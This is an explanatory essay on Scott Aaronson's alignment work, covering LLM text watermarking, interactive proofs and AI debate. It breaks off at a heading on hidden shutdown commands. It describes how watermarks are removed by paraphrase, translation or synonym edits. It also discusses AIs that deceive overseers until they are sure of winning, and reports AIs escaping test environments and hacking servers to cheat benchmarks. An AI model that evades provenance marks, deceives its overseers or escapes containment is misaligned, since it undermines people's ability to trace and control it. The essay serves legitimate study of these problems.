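# Scott Aaronson on what theoretical computer science can offer AI alignment

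## How Aaronson came to alignment and what he asks of a research problem

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, where he founded the Quantum Information Center. Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do, and how much time, memory or communication they need. Aaronson studied at Cornell and Berkeley and taught at MIT for nine years. According to SXSW's profile *Scott Aaronson*, his research has focused mainly on the capabilities and limits of quantum computers.

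Since 2022 Aaronson has also worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, even when the systems are more capable than people. He worked on it for two years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and now leads a small alignment group in Austin. His best-known contribution is a watermark, a statistical signal hidden in a language model's text. More broadly, he asks what theorems can add to a field that has advanced mostly by trial and error.

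### Four ideas from complexity theory

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For example, schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, or 10,000 steps when n is 100. Trying every setting of n on-off switches is not polynomial because it takes 2ⁿ steps. For 100 switches, that is about 10³⁰ steps, far too many to be practical. Theorists usually call an algorithm "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time.

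A *hardness assumption* is an unproved belief that no efficient algorithm solves some problem. RSA encryption, for instance, depends on the belief that ordinary computers cannot efficiently recover two large prime numbers from their product. (A large quantum computer could, so the kind of machine matters.)

A *pseudorandom function* uses a secret key to turn an input, such as the last four words of a text, into a number. The number looks random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can compute the same number again.

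An *NP certificate* is a short piece of evidence for a "yes" answer that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether any input makes a certain neural network output 1, such an input is a certificate, because running the network once confirms it. Aaronson points out in his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment* that this question is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have certificates. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that some answers are easy to check but infeasible to find.

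Hardness assumptions are useful for alignment because they cover every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. A guarantee based on such an assumption would hold even against an AI much cleverer than its overseers, as long as the assumption is true and the guarantee addresses the right danger. Aaronson has had more trouble with the second condition than the first, because someone has to define the danger mathematically before anyone can prove anything about it.

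### From arm's length to OpenAI

Aaronson began his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, in 2005. Within a year or so he knew the small community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long and forcefully argued that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, and they read each other's blogs. Aaronson never thought the worry was incoherent, and he saw no reason for the human brain to be the limit of intelligence. But he kept his distance from the movement because, even if he granted the danger, nobody gave him a satisfying answer to the question "What do you want me to do about it?"

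In *OpenAI!*, the June 2022 post announcing his move to OpenAI, Aaronson recalls that several commenters on his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He treated this as an amusing hypothetical and replied that money was not the main thing. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle, because he had a terrible record with subjects he took up out of duty. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. The company's pitch relied on IP=PSPACE, a well-known theorem about how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover.

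Aaronson planned to take one year of leave, working mostly from Texas and keeping 30% of his time for the quantum center. His former student Paul Christiano had already left quantum computing for AI safety and helped start OpenAI's safety group. Aaronson's leave grew to two years and was due to end in the summer of 2024, according to his post *Openness on OpenAI* from May of that year. By the time he wrote the post, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had resigned. They had recruited Aaronson and run his team, which OpenAI was now splitting up.

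### Experiments or theory

Aaronson was long reluctant to work on alignment because he thought a science needs either experiments or a clear mathematical theory to make progress. He explained this most fully in an April 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Experiments and theory both give researchers an external check that can show them they are wrong. Quantum computing relied on theory for decades, with hardly any experiments on an interesting scale, while deep learning has had abundant data and almost no theory to explain its success. String theory lacks both a full definition and direct experiments, and Aaronson thinks it has progressed partly because researchers have separated out pieces that are defined well enough to study on their own.

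Aaronson held that alignment had neither. Its leading thinkers reasoned from first principles about an arbitrarily powerful mind. He compared this to theology, adding that he meant no derision because the subject invites it. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a November 2022 talk to a student club in Austin, he warned that without outside correction, a field can slide into "cult-like dynamics", where the important problems are whichever ones the leaders call important.

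OpenAI then released the language model GPT-3, in 2020, and the image generator DALL-E. Neither could threaten humanity, but researchers could try safety measures on them and see which ones worked. An experiment by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt excited Aaronson most. If a user prompts a language model with a series of false answers, the model gives more of them. The researchers looked at the network's inner layers and found a representation of the true answer, which the later layers then overrode. The experiment tested the idea in a way that could have failed, though Aaronson noted that no known principle says the method has to work, and that the representation may only track what the training data treated as true.

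The argument also depends on lessons from today's models carrying over to dangerous ones. Aaronson supports this with an analogy to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Nobody knows how far off a proof is, but researchers have solved many problems that, as far as he can tell, any proof would require solving first. He thinks keeping GPT from giving bomb-making advice is that kind of problem for alignment.

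I would put less weight on the claim that alignment had nothing to work with before GPT-3. Aaronson credits Christiano with laying foundations for a "meaty mathematical theory", and Christiano's work with colleagues on debate between AIs dates from 2018. Aaronson has also changed his view of his absence from the field. In 2022 he defended it by arguing that research programs almost never succeed for decades against the scientific mainstream, though he admitted he might have a self-serving bias. By 2024 his fifteen years of mostly avoiding the subject seemed to him "a huge mistake", which is hard to explain if there had been no way to make progress.

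### "Reform" alignment and its critics

In *Reform AI Alignment*, a November 2022 post, Aaronson responds to people who dismiss alignment as a religion by saying that, if it is one, it has grown large enough to have a Reform branch alongside the Orthodox one of Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI. He lists eight differences between the branches, two of which concern how to do research. The Orthodox, as he describes them, take little interest in safety work on existing systems, because the dangers of those systems look trivial beside those of a superhuman agent. The Reform camp sees such work as one of the only ways to learn which ideas are promising. The Orthodox also feel they must reject the norms of mainstream science as too slow, while the Reform camp wants mainstream scientists to join in.

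Reform thinkers also expect a slow disaster more than a sudden takeover, and fear human misuse of AI at least as much as AI with aims of its own. They doubt that intelligence alone is enough to take control of the physical world, and they see AI risk as connected to other dangers such as war. They want public support, and they distrust plans for a single drastic "pivotal act" that would stop anyone from building a misaligned AI.

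As for the size of the risk, Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), puts at about 2% the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction, with a similar or higher chance that it plays such a role in saving humanity. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, jokes that he got the figure by taking the geometric mean of his rationalist friends' 50% and his other friends' 0.1%. (That does come to 2.2%.)

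In the comments under the *Reform* post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered all eight points. He called the description of the Orthodox attitude to existing systems lopsided but basically right. He agreed that feedback from reality is hard to get, and said this is a main reason for Orthodox pessimism, because people have a terrible record of solving problems without it. But he asked how, concretely, studying DALL-E's failures would show anyone which methods will align an agent that may be deceiving them. He rejected the contrast over mainstream science as unfair, saying that the Orthodox would love to have mainstream science on board and only doubt that it will move in time.

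Aaronson answered the first point by listing lessons from the last few years. Machine learning does spectacularly well with a clear goal and plenty of data, and much worse without them. Intellectual and artistic work turned out to be easier to automate than robust physical work. A little reinforcement learning on top of a language model suppresses a surprising amount of misbehavior, and researchers can find something like a model's "true beliefs" behind its false answers. Only the last two lessons bear on Kokotajlo's question, and neither settles it, since the models in those experiments were not trying to defeat the test. Aaronson gave more support for his view on mainstream science. He compared science to the Bitcoin blockchain and said that research communities that broke away to start their own chain have mostly ended badly.

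Other readers disliked the labels. One commenter found the framing aggressive and thought it didn't match how opinions actually group together, since many people who don't expect doom are wary of public advocacy, and many who fear misaligned superintelligence expect the first one to come from something like the Manhattan Project. That description of the field seems right to me. The labels describe Aaronson's own research taste better than they describe who believes what.

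A more serious objection is that nobody can experiment repeatedly on the systems that matter most. An agent able to overpower its overseers may leave no chance for a second trial, and if it behaves well until it is sure of winning, every earlier trial will look reassuring. On this view, theory has to come first. When Filan raised a version of this objection, Aaronson said that if harmless-looking systems turned into expert plotters overnight, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that the problem sounds impossible. He thought it more likely that the ability to deceive would develop gradually, like other abilities. When GPT was asked to write a sorting program that secretly mistreated the number five, it produced code with a condition named "not five" that actually checked for five, which Aaronson rated as about the level of a preschooler.

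Boaz Barak, another theoretical computer scientist, holds much the same view. He and Ben Edelman published a long essay at almost the same time as the *Reform* post, and Aaronson remarked on how much the two had in common. In a comment on Aaronson's March 2023 post, Barak doubted that an AI could feign cooperation flawlessly until the right moment, because modern AIs do nothing flawlessly.

Events since then have partly supported both sides. In his August post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson (2026) acknowledges that several AIs had broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers, as the rationalists had been widely ridiculed for predicting. He adds that the AIs did so to cheat on benchmarks and killed nobody. A gradualist expects visible, survivable failures like these to come first, but they are not evidence that later failures will also be visible.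 Aaronson had also granted in 2025 that methods with only empirical support may stop working against a superintelligence.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, had argued under the *Reform* post that proving theorems is also a way of getting feedback, because most of our uncertainty about AI concerns algorithms, and without theory it is unclear how results about current systems generalize. Aaronson's principle allows for this, since he asks for experiments *or* theory.

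### Three conditions, and a game of Minesweeper

Aaronson told an audience in Austin in 2022 that, for his own projects, he had looked for ideas that OpenAI could deploy in GPT or other current systems, that addressed a real safety worry, and to which theoretical computer science could contribute. He had been afraid that nothing would meet all three conditions. He summarized his advice in the slides for a talk in Montenegro the next spring, *Reform AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2023): "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!"

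Aaronson's conditions exclude many problems, including some his employers most wanted solved. In their weekly calls, Sutskever would encourage the concrete projects and then ask for the complexity-theoretic definition of an AI that loves humanity. Aaronson would promise to keep thinking about it. Two years later, in a comment under *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that problems of the form "formalize X" are very common, but it is rare to find one that someone has already formalized, with a conjecture to prove or disprove.

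One of his first ideas shows that a problem can appeal to a theorist without leading to progress. Standard learning theory studies how many examples a learner needs, in settings where a bad guess does little harm. Aaronson wanted a theory for settings where the wrong query kills the learner, so it must start with queries it knows are safe and use the answers to find more. He called this "Minesweeper learning", after the computer game in which each safe square reveals how many mines are next to it and hitting a mine ends the game. Playing Minesweeper optimally is NP-hard, but Aaronson knew of no results on how hard typical boards are, nor of any nontrivial bound on an optimal player's chance of winning. He was also unsure whether the work would contribute to AI safety at all.

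Kosoy had already pointed out an obstacle in a comment under *OpenAI!*. Over a long time horizon, even approximating the best strategy is NP-hard when the environment contains traps, while a polynomial-time method exists when it doesn't. She had also considered a learner that begins with a safe strategy and gradually widens it, much as Aaronson proposed, but saw that such a learner is inherently unable to take long-term risks, even worthwhile ones. Aaronson still listed learning in dangerous environments as a promising direction in his 2023 slides. He did not include it among the problems he discussed in his 2025 talk, and the questions he posed about it remain open. He instead spent most of his early effort at OpenAI on the watermark, which met all three of his conditions.

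## Watermarking the text that language models write

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software outside the network then uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Aaronson's watermark changes only the draw, replacing the true random numbers with the output of a pseudorandom function of a secret key and the last few tokens. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can later check whether the text fits those numbers more closely than chance would predict.

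### How the scheme picks a token

Suppose the model gives token i the probability p_i, and the pseudorandom function gives it a number r_i between 0 and 1. The system picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i). The exponent handicaps unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.01 has its r raised to the 100th power, so it usually wins only if r is very close to 1. Here is one step with three candidates:

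| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) | −ln(r)/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 3.47 |

The second token wins, although the model thought the first was likelier.

This rule still chooses token i with probability exactly p_i, so it doesn't skew the model's choices. Taking logarithms shows that the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i) is also the one with the smallest −ln(r_i)/p_i. If r_i is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln(r_i)/p_i is greater than t exactly when r_i is less than e^(−p_i·t), which happens with probability e^(−p_i·t). So −ln(r_i)/p_i behaves like a random waiting time, exponentially distributed with rate p_i.

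Each token can be thought of as having an alarm clock, which tends to ring sooner if the token is likelier. The density for clock i ringing first, at time t, is p_i·e^(−p_i·t) times the probability e^(−p_j·t) that each other clock j is still silent. Because the probabilities p add up to 1, this product is p_i·e^(−t). Integrating over all t gives p_i, the probability that clock i rings first. The Meta paper *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) calls this an exponential race. It is more commonly called the Gumbel-max trick, because −ln(−ln r) follows a Gumbel distribution.

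Aaronson says the watermark doesn't degrade the output at all, because it changes only how the software uses the model's probabilities. This is true for any single token, averaged over keys, but needs qualifying for whole answers. As Sander and colleagues point out, once the key is fixed, the same context always leads to the same token, so a user who asks a question twice gets the same answer. Short runs of tokens also recur within a text, especially in code, and each time the same r values tilt the choice the same way. One fix is to draw ordinary random numbers whenever a run repeats.

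### What the detector adds up

To test a text, the detector recomputes r for each token in it and adds up the values of ln(1/(1−r)). It needs only the text and the key, not the model, the prompt or the probabilities. In the example above, the winning token has r = 0.9 and adds ln(10), or about 2.3. If a person wrote the text, each r is a random number, and each token adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

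If each token is a choice between two equally likely options, the system picks the one with the larger r. The token's score is then the larger of two independent exponential variables, which averages 1 + 1/2. Over 200 such tokens, the expected total is 300 with the watermark and 200 without it. The standard deviation without the watermark is √200, or about 14, so the gap is about seven standard deviations, and a threshold of 250 would rarely misclassify watermarked or unwatermarked text. Detection gets easier with more options, because the average score per watermarked token with k equally likely options is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, or about 2.9 for ten options.

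Real text offers less choice than this at many steps. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the next token is, and it is zero when only one token is possible. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson said he could prove a bound on the number of tokens a detector needs. The bound grows as log(1/α)/δ², where α is the acceptable error rate and δ is the average entropy per token. On average, each watermarked token scores above 1 by at least π²/6 − 1 (about 0.64) times its entropy, measured in natural logarithms. Over n tokens the signal therefore grows like δn, while the noise grows only like √n. Halving the entropy quadruples the amount of text the detector needs, but cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

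The square in that formula comes from adding up scores, and a better test can avoid it. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compare the limits of different tests when the model is nearly certain of each token. If the most likely token has probability 1 − Δ, a test that adds up scores needs on the order of 1/Δ² tokens of unedited text, while the best test for the Gumbel scheme needs about 1/Δ. For Δ = 0.01, that means 10,000 tokens compared with 100, ignoring constant factors.

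No test can detect the watermark in text with zero entropy. Aaronson's example is a list of the first hundred prime numbers. The model gives each correct next token a probability near 1, so it picks that token whatever its r is, and the list scores no higher than one that a person typed. Storing every output in a database wouldn't help either, since a match would not show that the list came from GPT. Aaronson also worried that a database lookup could reveal how other people had been using the model. Computer code has the same problem to a lesser degree, and *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) presents watermarks designed for such low-entropy text.

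### Ways to remove the mark

Aaronson never presented the watermark as hard to remove. He said in 2022 that it would survive a few inserted or deleted words, because the score is a sum over short runs of tokens, but not a paraphrase by another AI. By 2025 his standard example of how to remove it was a student who asks ChatGPT for a term paper in French and pastes it into Google Translate.

How much editing the watermark can withstand depends on how many earlier tokens the pseudorandom function uses. If it uses the previous three, a token keeps its r only if it and those three are all unchanged. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about 66% of the positions still carry the signal (0.9⁴). If the editor replaces 25%, only 32% do, and the detector needs roughly ten times as much text as it would without editing to be equally sure. A shorter window would withstand editing better,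 but the same runs of tokens would recur more often.

If the company keeps the key secret, everyone else depends on the company to run the test. If it publishes the key, anyone can edit a text until the score drops, or write something that scores high and claim the model wrote it. Sander and colleagues propose a compromise with a public key and a private key. Anyone can run a weaker test with the public key, and the company can use the private key to run the full test and expose tampering with the public signal.

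### What later theorists proved

Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir set a stricter requirement than correct probabilities at each step. They call a watermark *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, however many queries it makes. Aaronson's basic scheme doesn't meet this definition, because repeating the same prompt reveals the watermark. In their construction, the model starts each answer with ordinary random sampling. Once the opening contains enough randomness, the software feeds it into the pseudorandom function and uses the results to choose the rest. A sufficiently random opening almost never occurs twice, so the pseudorandom numbers almost never repeat. They also proved that a text must contain some minimum of randomness to carry an undetectable watermark, which generalizes the example of the primes. The scheme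 is vulnerable to editing, because changing a word in the opening can destroy the signal in what follows.

Christ and Gunn dealt with this in 2024 by inventing *pseudorandom codes*. An ordinary error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some of the symbols change. A pseudorandom code does this while making the coded string look random to anyone without the key. Using such a string as the source of randomness for the model's choices produces an undetectable watermark that survives random substitutions and deletions in a constant fraction of the text. The proof relies on cryptographic hardness assumptions and requires text with enough entropy. It also covers only random errors, and the changes a translator makes aren't random.

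In 2023 Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, no watermark can withstand a determined attacker. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and that, over many steps, can lead from any good answer to almost any other. The attacker repeatedly changes a small piece of the text and keeps the change if the answer is still good. Eventually the text is close to a random sample of all good answers, so a detector that still flagged it would have to flag much unwatermarked text too. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works, and the model that makes the changes can be weaker than the one that wrote the text.

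This doesn't contradict Christ and Gunn, who allow only a limited amount of random damage. The theorem's second assumption is more questionable. It seems plausible for a paragraph of marketing copy, but small edits to a long essay might improve every sentence without ever changing the argument. Aaronson asked in 2025 whether one could watermark the ideas in a text so that the mark survives translation, and how to define such a watermark. If attackers can move from one set of ideas to another through small edits, the theorem rules out that kind of watermark too.

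All of these watermarks except the last kind also assume that the company runs the model. Someone who downloads a model's weights can delete the software that adds the watermark during sampling. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues therefore put the watermark in the weights themselves.

### From prototype to legal requirement

OpenAI had a working prototype by November 2022, built by its engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner. A few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal, and Aaronson hoped the company would include the watermark in future GPT releases, but it didn't. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that a watermark and detector had been ready for about a year while the company argued over whether to release them. Some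 ChatGPT users had said they would use the product less if it marked their text. OpenAI also cited concerns that bad actors could get around the watermark and that it might disproportionately harm groups such as non-English speakers.

In December 2025 Aaronson wrote that OpenAI had never deployed his method, partly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor. He added that Google DeepMind had deployed something "extremely similar" in Gemini as part of SynthID, its watermarking system. But Google rarely granted access to the detector, so it was little help to the professors who kept asking him how to catch cheating.

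SynthID's text watermark chooses each token by a tournament. According to BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text*, the software first draws 2^m candidates from the model's own probabilities for a tournament with m rounds. The key and the preceding tokens assign each possible token a 0 or 1 for every round. In each round, the software pairs the candidates, advances the one with the higher number, and breaks ties at random. Because the numbers don't depend on which tokens the model prefers, no token gains an advantage on average over keys. The basic idea is the same as Aaronson's, but the method of choosing the winner is different.

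European law then changed companies' incentives. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to make AI-generated text detectable by machine, as far as this is technically feasible. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, according to a guide from the software company Adobe, so metadata, logging or fingerprints might also meet the requirement. Anthropic announced a text watermark in August 2026. It is based on SynthID, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organizations.

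OpenAI followed on October 5, 2026, with a watermark called textGrain. Its announcement, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would carry the mark in the EU within weeks, business customers anywhere could switch it on for their own products, and only approved researchers and expert organizations could use the detector. Outside the EU, the watermark is off by default. This fits Aaronson's account of why OpenAI initially held back. A company that marks its text voluntarily risks losing customers, but a rule that also covers its competitors removes much of that risk.

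### How textGrain relates to Aaronson's scheme

Aaronson's remark that OpenAI never deployed his method is therefore out of date if taken to mean that the company doesn't watermark text, though textGrain is not quite his method. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe it as a cross between the Gumbel scheme and an older approach that uses a key to secretly mark some tokens as "green" and makes those tokens more likely. textGrain's detector uses the same score as Aaronson's, the sum of −ln(1−Y), where Y is a keyed number between 0 and 1.

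The main difference is that in Aaronson's scheme the key and the context determine the next token, whereas in textGrain the key only shifts the probabilities and a fresh random draw then picks the token. The paper's first author, Li Xiang, gave an example in an interview with the Chinese science reporter 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose the model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the keys could raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half could lower it to 30%. Averaged over all the keys, the two words are still equally likely, and with any one key the model can still choose either. An "entropy budget" limits how much of the model's randomness the key can use.

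This gives users more varied answers but makes the watermark harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that the basic form of textGrain produces an undetectable watermark in some heavily edited or predictable texts where the Gumbel scheme would still work. They also built a toy scheme that keeps the same amount of randomness and avoids this loss, so the loss comes from textGrain's construction rather than the amount of randomness.

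In OpenAI's own tests, the detector, set to a 1% false-positive rate, caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, as the entropy argument predicts. 樊 reports that in a separate test on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% after they replaced 25%. A student could make these substitutions in a few minutes with a thesaurus. At the 1% false-positive rate, a university that tested 10,000 honest essays would expect to accuse about 100 innocent students.

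Researchers still use the original Gumbel trick. Meta's TextSeal2 builds on it, and so does the watermark in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which the French AI company Mistral published on December 2, 2026. Mistral's version restores variety by choosing at random among several hidden sets of keys for each request. In Mistral's tests, it detected 91–95% of 256-token answers at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than the rival schemes did. TextSeal2 came first in Meta's tests, and OpenAI said textGrain matched or beat every scheme it tried, so these rankings deserve some suspicion. In Meta's comparison on 200-token answers, TextSeal2 caught 91% and both textGrain and SynthID caught 89%, a difference within the margin of error.

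Larger gaps appear with *speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft several tokens for it to check. When the large model rejects a draft token, the software has to choose a replacement, which may lose the watermark. Under one common setup, Sander and colleagues found that detection dropped to 67% for textGrain and 50% for SynthID, while TextSeal2 held at 89%. textGrain's own recipe brought its detection back up to 84%, but the model produced 5% fewer tokens per round. By 2026 much of the competition was over engineering problems like this one, which Aaronson's original analysis did not have to consider.

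### Does watermarking count as alignment?

Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment have told him that they want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, and don't much care whether undergraduates use ChatGPT for their term papers. He has given three answers. In 2022 he argued that most of the misuses he could think of, from propaganda to impersonation, depend on hiding the AI's involvement, so a watermark would make nearly all of them harder. In his 2023 interview with Filan, he said that work on small misuses is a step toward the larger problem, the same answer he gave about bomb-making advice. And in 2025 he said that watermarking raises the deep, general question of in what senses, if any, people can stamp an AI so that its outputs are always recognizable as its own.

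The first answer has weakened as good models have become available to download. A government that wants to flood the internet with propaganda can run one on its own computers without a watermark. Watermarking mostly helps detect text from people who use a commercial service and don't bother to disguise the result. The think tank CEPA objects that even then, a watermark can show only that AI was involved in writing a text, not how much of the thinking a person did.

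The second answer supports research on current models in general but gives no special reason to work on watermarks. A watermark doesn't change a model's goals or behavior. The sampling software adds it, so an AI that had taken over its own servers could turn it off. Before then, it might help an investigator trace messages a model had sent without permission, but only if the model hadn't paraphrased them first.

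The remaining question, about stamping an AI's outputs, is the best case for calling this alignment research. It concerns what people can guarantee about a system that may be cleverer than they are, and it is precise enough that theorists have proved both positive and negative results. The watermarks from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI provide an answer only for choices among tokens, and nobody has yet settled on a definition of watermarking for ideas.

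## Interactive proofs and hidden off switches for AI stronger than its overseers

A watermark can help show that an AI wrote an answer, but not that the answer is true. The alignment team that recruited Aaronson to OpenAI was most excited about checking whether answers are true, because complexity theorists already had something that looked like a solution. In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust, and catches the prover if it lies. In case an AI turned out to be dangerous anyway, Aaronson also proposed giving it a secret shutdown command that it couldn't find in its own weights.

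### Checking a prover who knows more than you do

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a prover can demonstrate to a polynomial-time verifier that asks random questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the two classes are the same, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover, however clever, has at most a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

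Aaronson's favorite illustration is chess. Suppose an alien that has worked out every possible game announces that White can always force a win. Beating all our grandmasters would show only that the alien plays better than people do. With an interactive proof, it could convince us that Black has no defense at all, and we would only have to ask it some questions about algebra. (Strictly, the theorem covers chess on boards of any size, with a limit on the length of the game that grows polynomially with the board.)

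Any logical formula can be written as a polynomial. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x AND y" equals xy, "NOT x" equals 1 − x, and "x OR y" equals x + y − xy. The polynomial also has values at inputs with no logical meaning, such as x = 7. The verifier does its arithmetic in a finite field, for example the whole numbers modulo a prime q. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so if the prover sends a false polynomial, a check at one random point fails to catch it with probability at most d/q. With d = 100 and q around a billion, that probability is at most about one in ten million.

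For example, suppose the verifier asks how many of the four settings of x and y make "x OR y" true. The answer is 3, but the prover claims 4. The verifier then asks the prover to add up x + y − xy over y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x free. The correct result is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it sends 2x + 1.

Working modulo 101, the verifier picks a random x, say 7. The false polynomial gives 15 there and the true one gives 8, so the prover has to defend a new false claim, that the sum over y at x = 7 is 15. It sends a polynomial in y consistent with that claim. The verifier picks a random y and checks the polynomial's value there by computing x + y − xy itself. Each false polynomial agrees with the true one on at most one of the 101 points, so the false claim passes both rounds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

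The same method works for a formula with 1,000 variables, where the verifier needs only 1,000 rounds to check a count over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings. If no variable appears more than 100 times and the field has about 10¹⁸ elements, the verifier accepts a false count with probability at most 10⁻¹³. Chess needs an extra step, because "White has a move such that, whatever Black replies..." alternates between *some* and *every*, and each alternation can double the degree. The standard proof adds rounds that reduce the degree again.

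This guarantee rests on how often two polynomials can agree, not on a hardness assumption, so it would hold against a prover of unlimited intelligence. Aaronson mentions two related theorems that interested OpenAI. In MIP = NEXP, the verifier can check even harder claims by questioning two provers who can't talk to each other. By the PCP theorem, a prover can write out a proof so that the verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen symbols of it.

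### The claim that nobody can write down

Each of these protocols starts with a formula, which for chess comes from the rules. To use an interactive proof on an AI's intentions, someone would first have to write "this AI will be nice to humans" as mathematics, and nobody has. Aaronson called this the heart of the problem in 2022, and three years later he put it at about 90% of the problem. Sutskever was asking for this formula in his weekly requests for a mathematical definition of goodness.

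In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson went through some attempts to supply one, but a verifier couldn't start from any of them. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the most famous, but Asimov's stories are mostly about situations where the laws fail. Developers could instead have an AI learn values from fables and children's stories, though an AI that had learned the consensus values of 1700 would have accepted slavery. Yudkowsky's proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have the AI predict what people would want after spending something like 10,000 years refining their moral views.

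A weak checker can verify a stronger AI's work when the claim is already formal, as recent mathematics shows. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proofs came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The checking program is far less capable than the AIs that found the proofs, but people can rely on its result without trusting those AIs. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture. This is easier for VP and VNP, which have textbook definitions, than it would be for niceness, which has none.

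Some narrower claims about AI could also be formal. Engineers can already prove that certain programs never access certain files, and Aaronson's department in Austin is a leader in this kind of work. But such a proof covers only the dangers someone thought to specify.

### Debate with a human judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a person's judgment in place of the missing formula. Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, each trying to expose the flaws in the other's case, and the person decides who won. Aaronson compares this to listening to physicists talk about Euclidean wormholes. He can't tell whether to believe a single physicist, but he is a little better at judging when several argue with each other.

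A polynomial-time judge who reads a single written argument can settle questions in NP, but a judge who watches two perfect players debate can settle any question in PSPACE. In chess, for example, the two sides can play out the game, and a judge who knows only the rules can see who won.

Irving and his coauthors tested a toy version with an image classifier as the judge. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal one pixel each. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake any, which makes this an easier setting than a debate in words.

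These theorems also assume that the honest side has unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI, described in 2020 a problem that arises without it. A dishonest debater can offer an argument of 100 plausible steps, knowing that one of them is wrong but not which. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but still be unable to find the bad step, and every step the judge looks at seems fine.

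*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, addressed this in 2025 by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the 100-step example, the estimator can give every step 99% without finding the flaw. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is then about 37%. A prover who also doesn't know where the flaw is will struggle to identify a wrong estimate.

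The three proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A long chain in which every link matters, like many mathematical proofs, may not qualify, because changing the estimate from 99% to 99.9% raises the 37% to 90%.

Debate also needs a judge who answers the small questions correctly. This is a much weaker requirement than defining goodness, and it seems reasonable for many factual questions. It is less clear that "will this AI still be nice to us when it is in charge?" breaks down into questions that a person can answer reliably. In his October 2025 talk, Aaronson raised the formalization problem again and said he still hoped "to do something exciting here", but he had no theorem yet.

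### A shutdown command hidden in the weights

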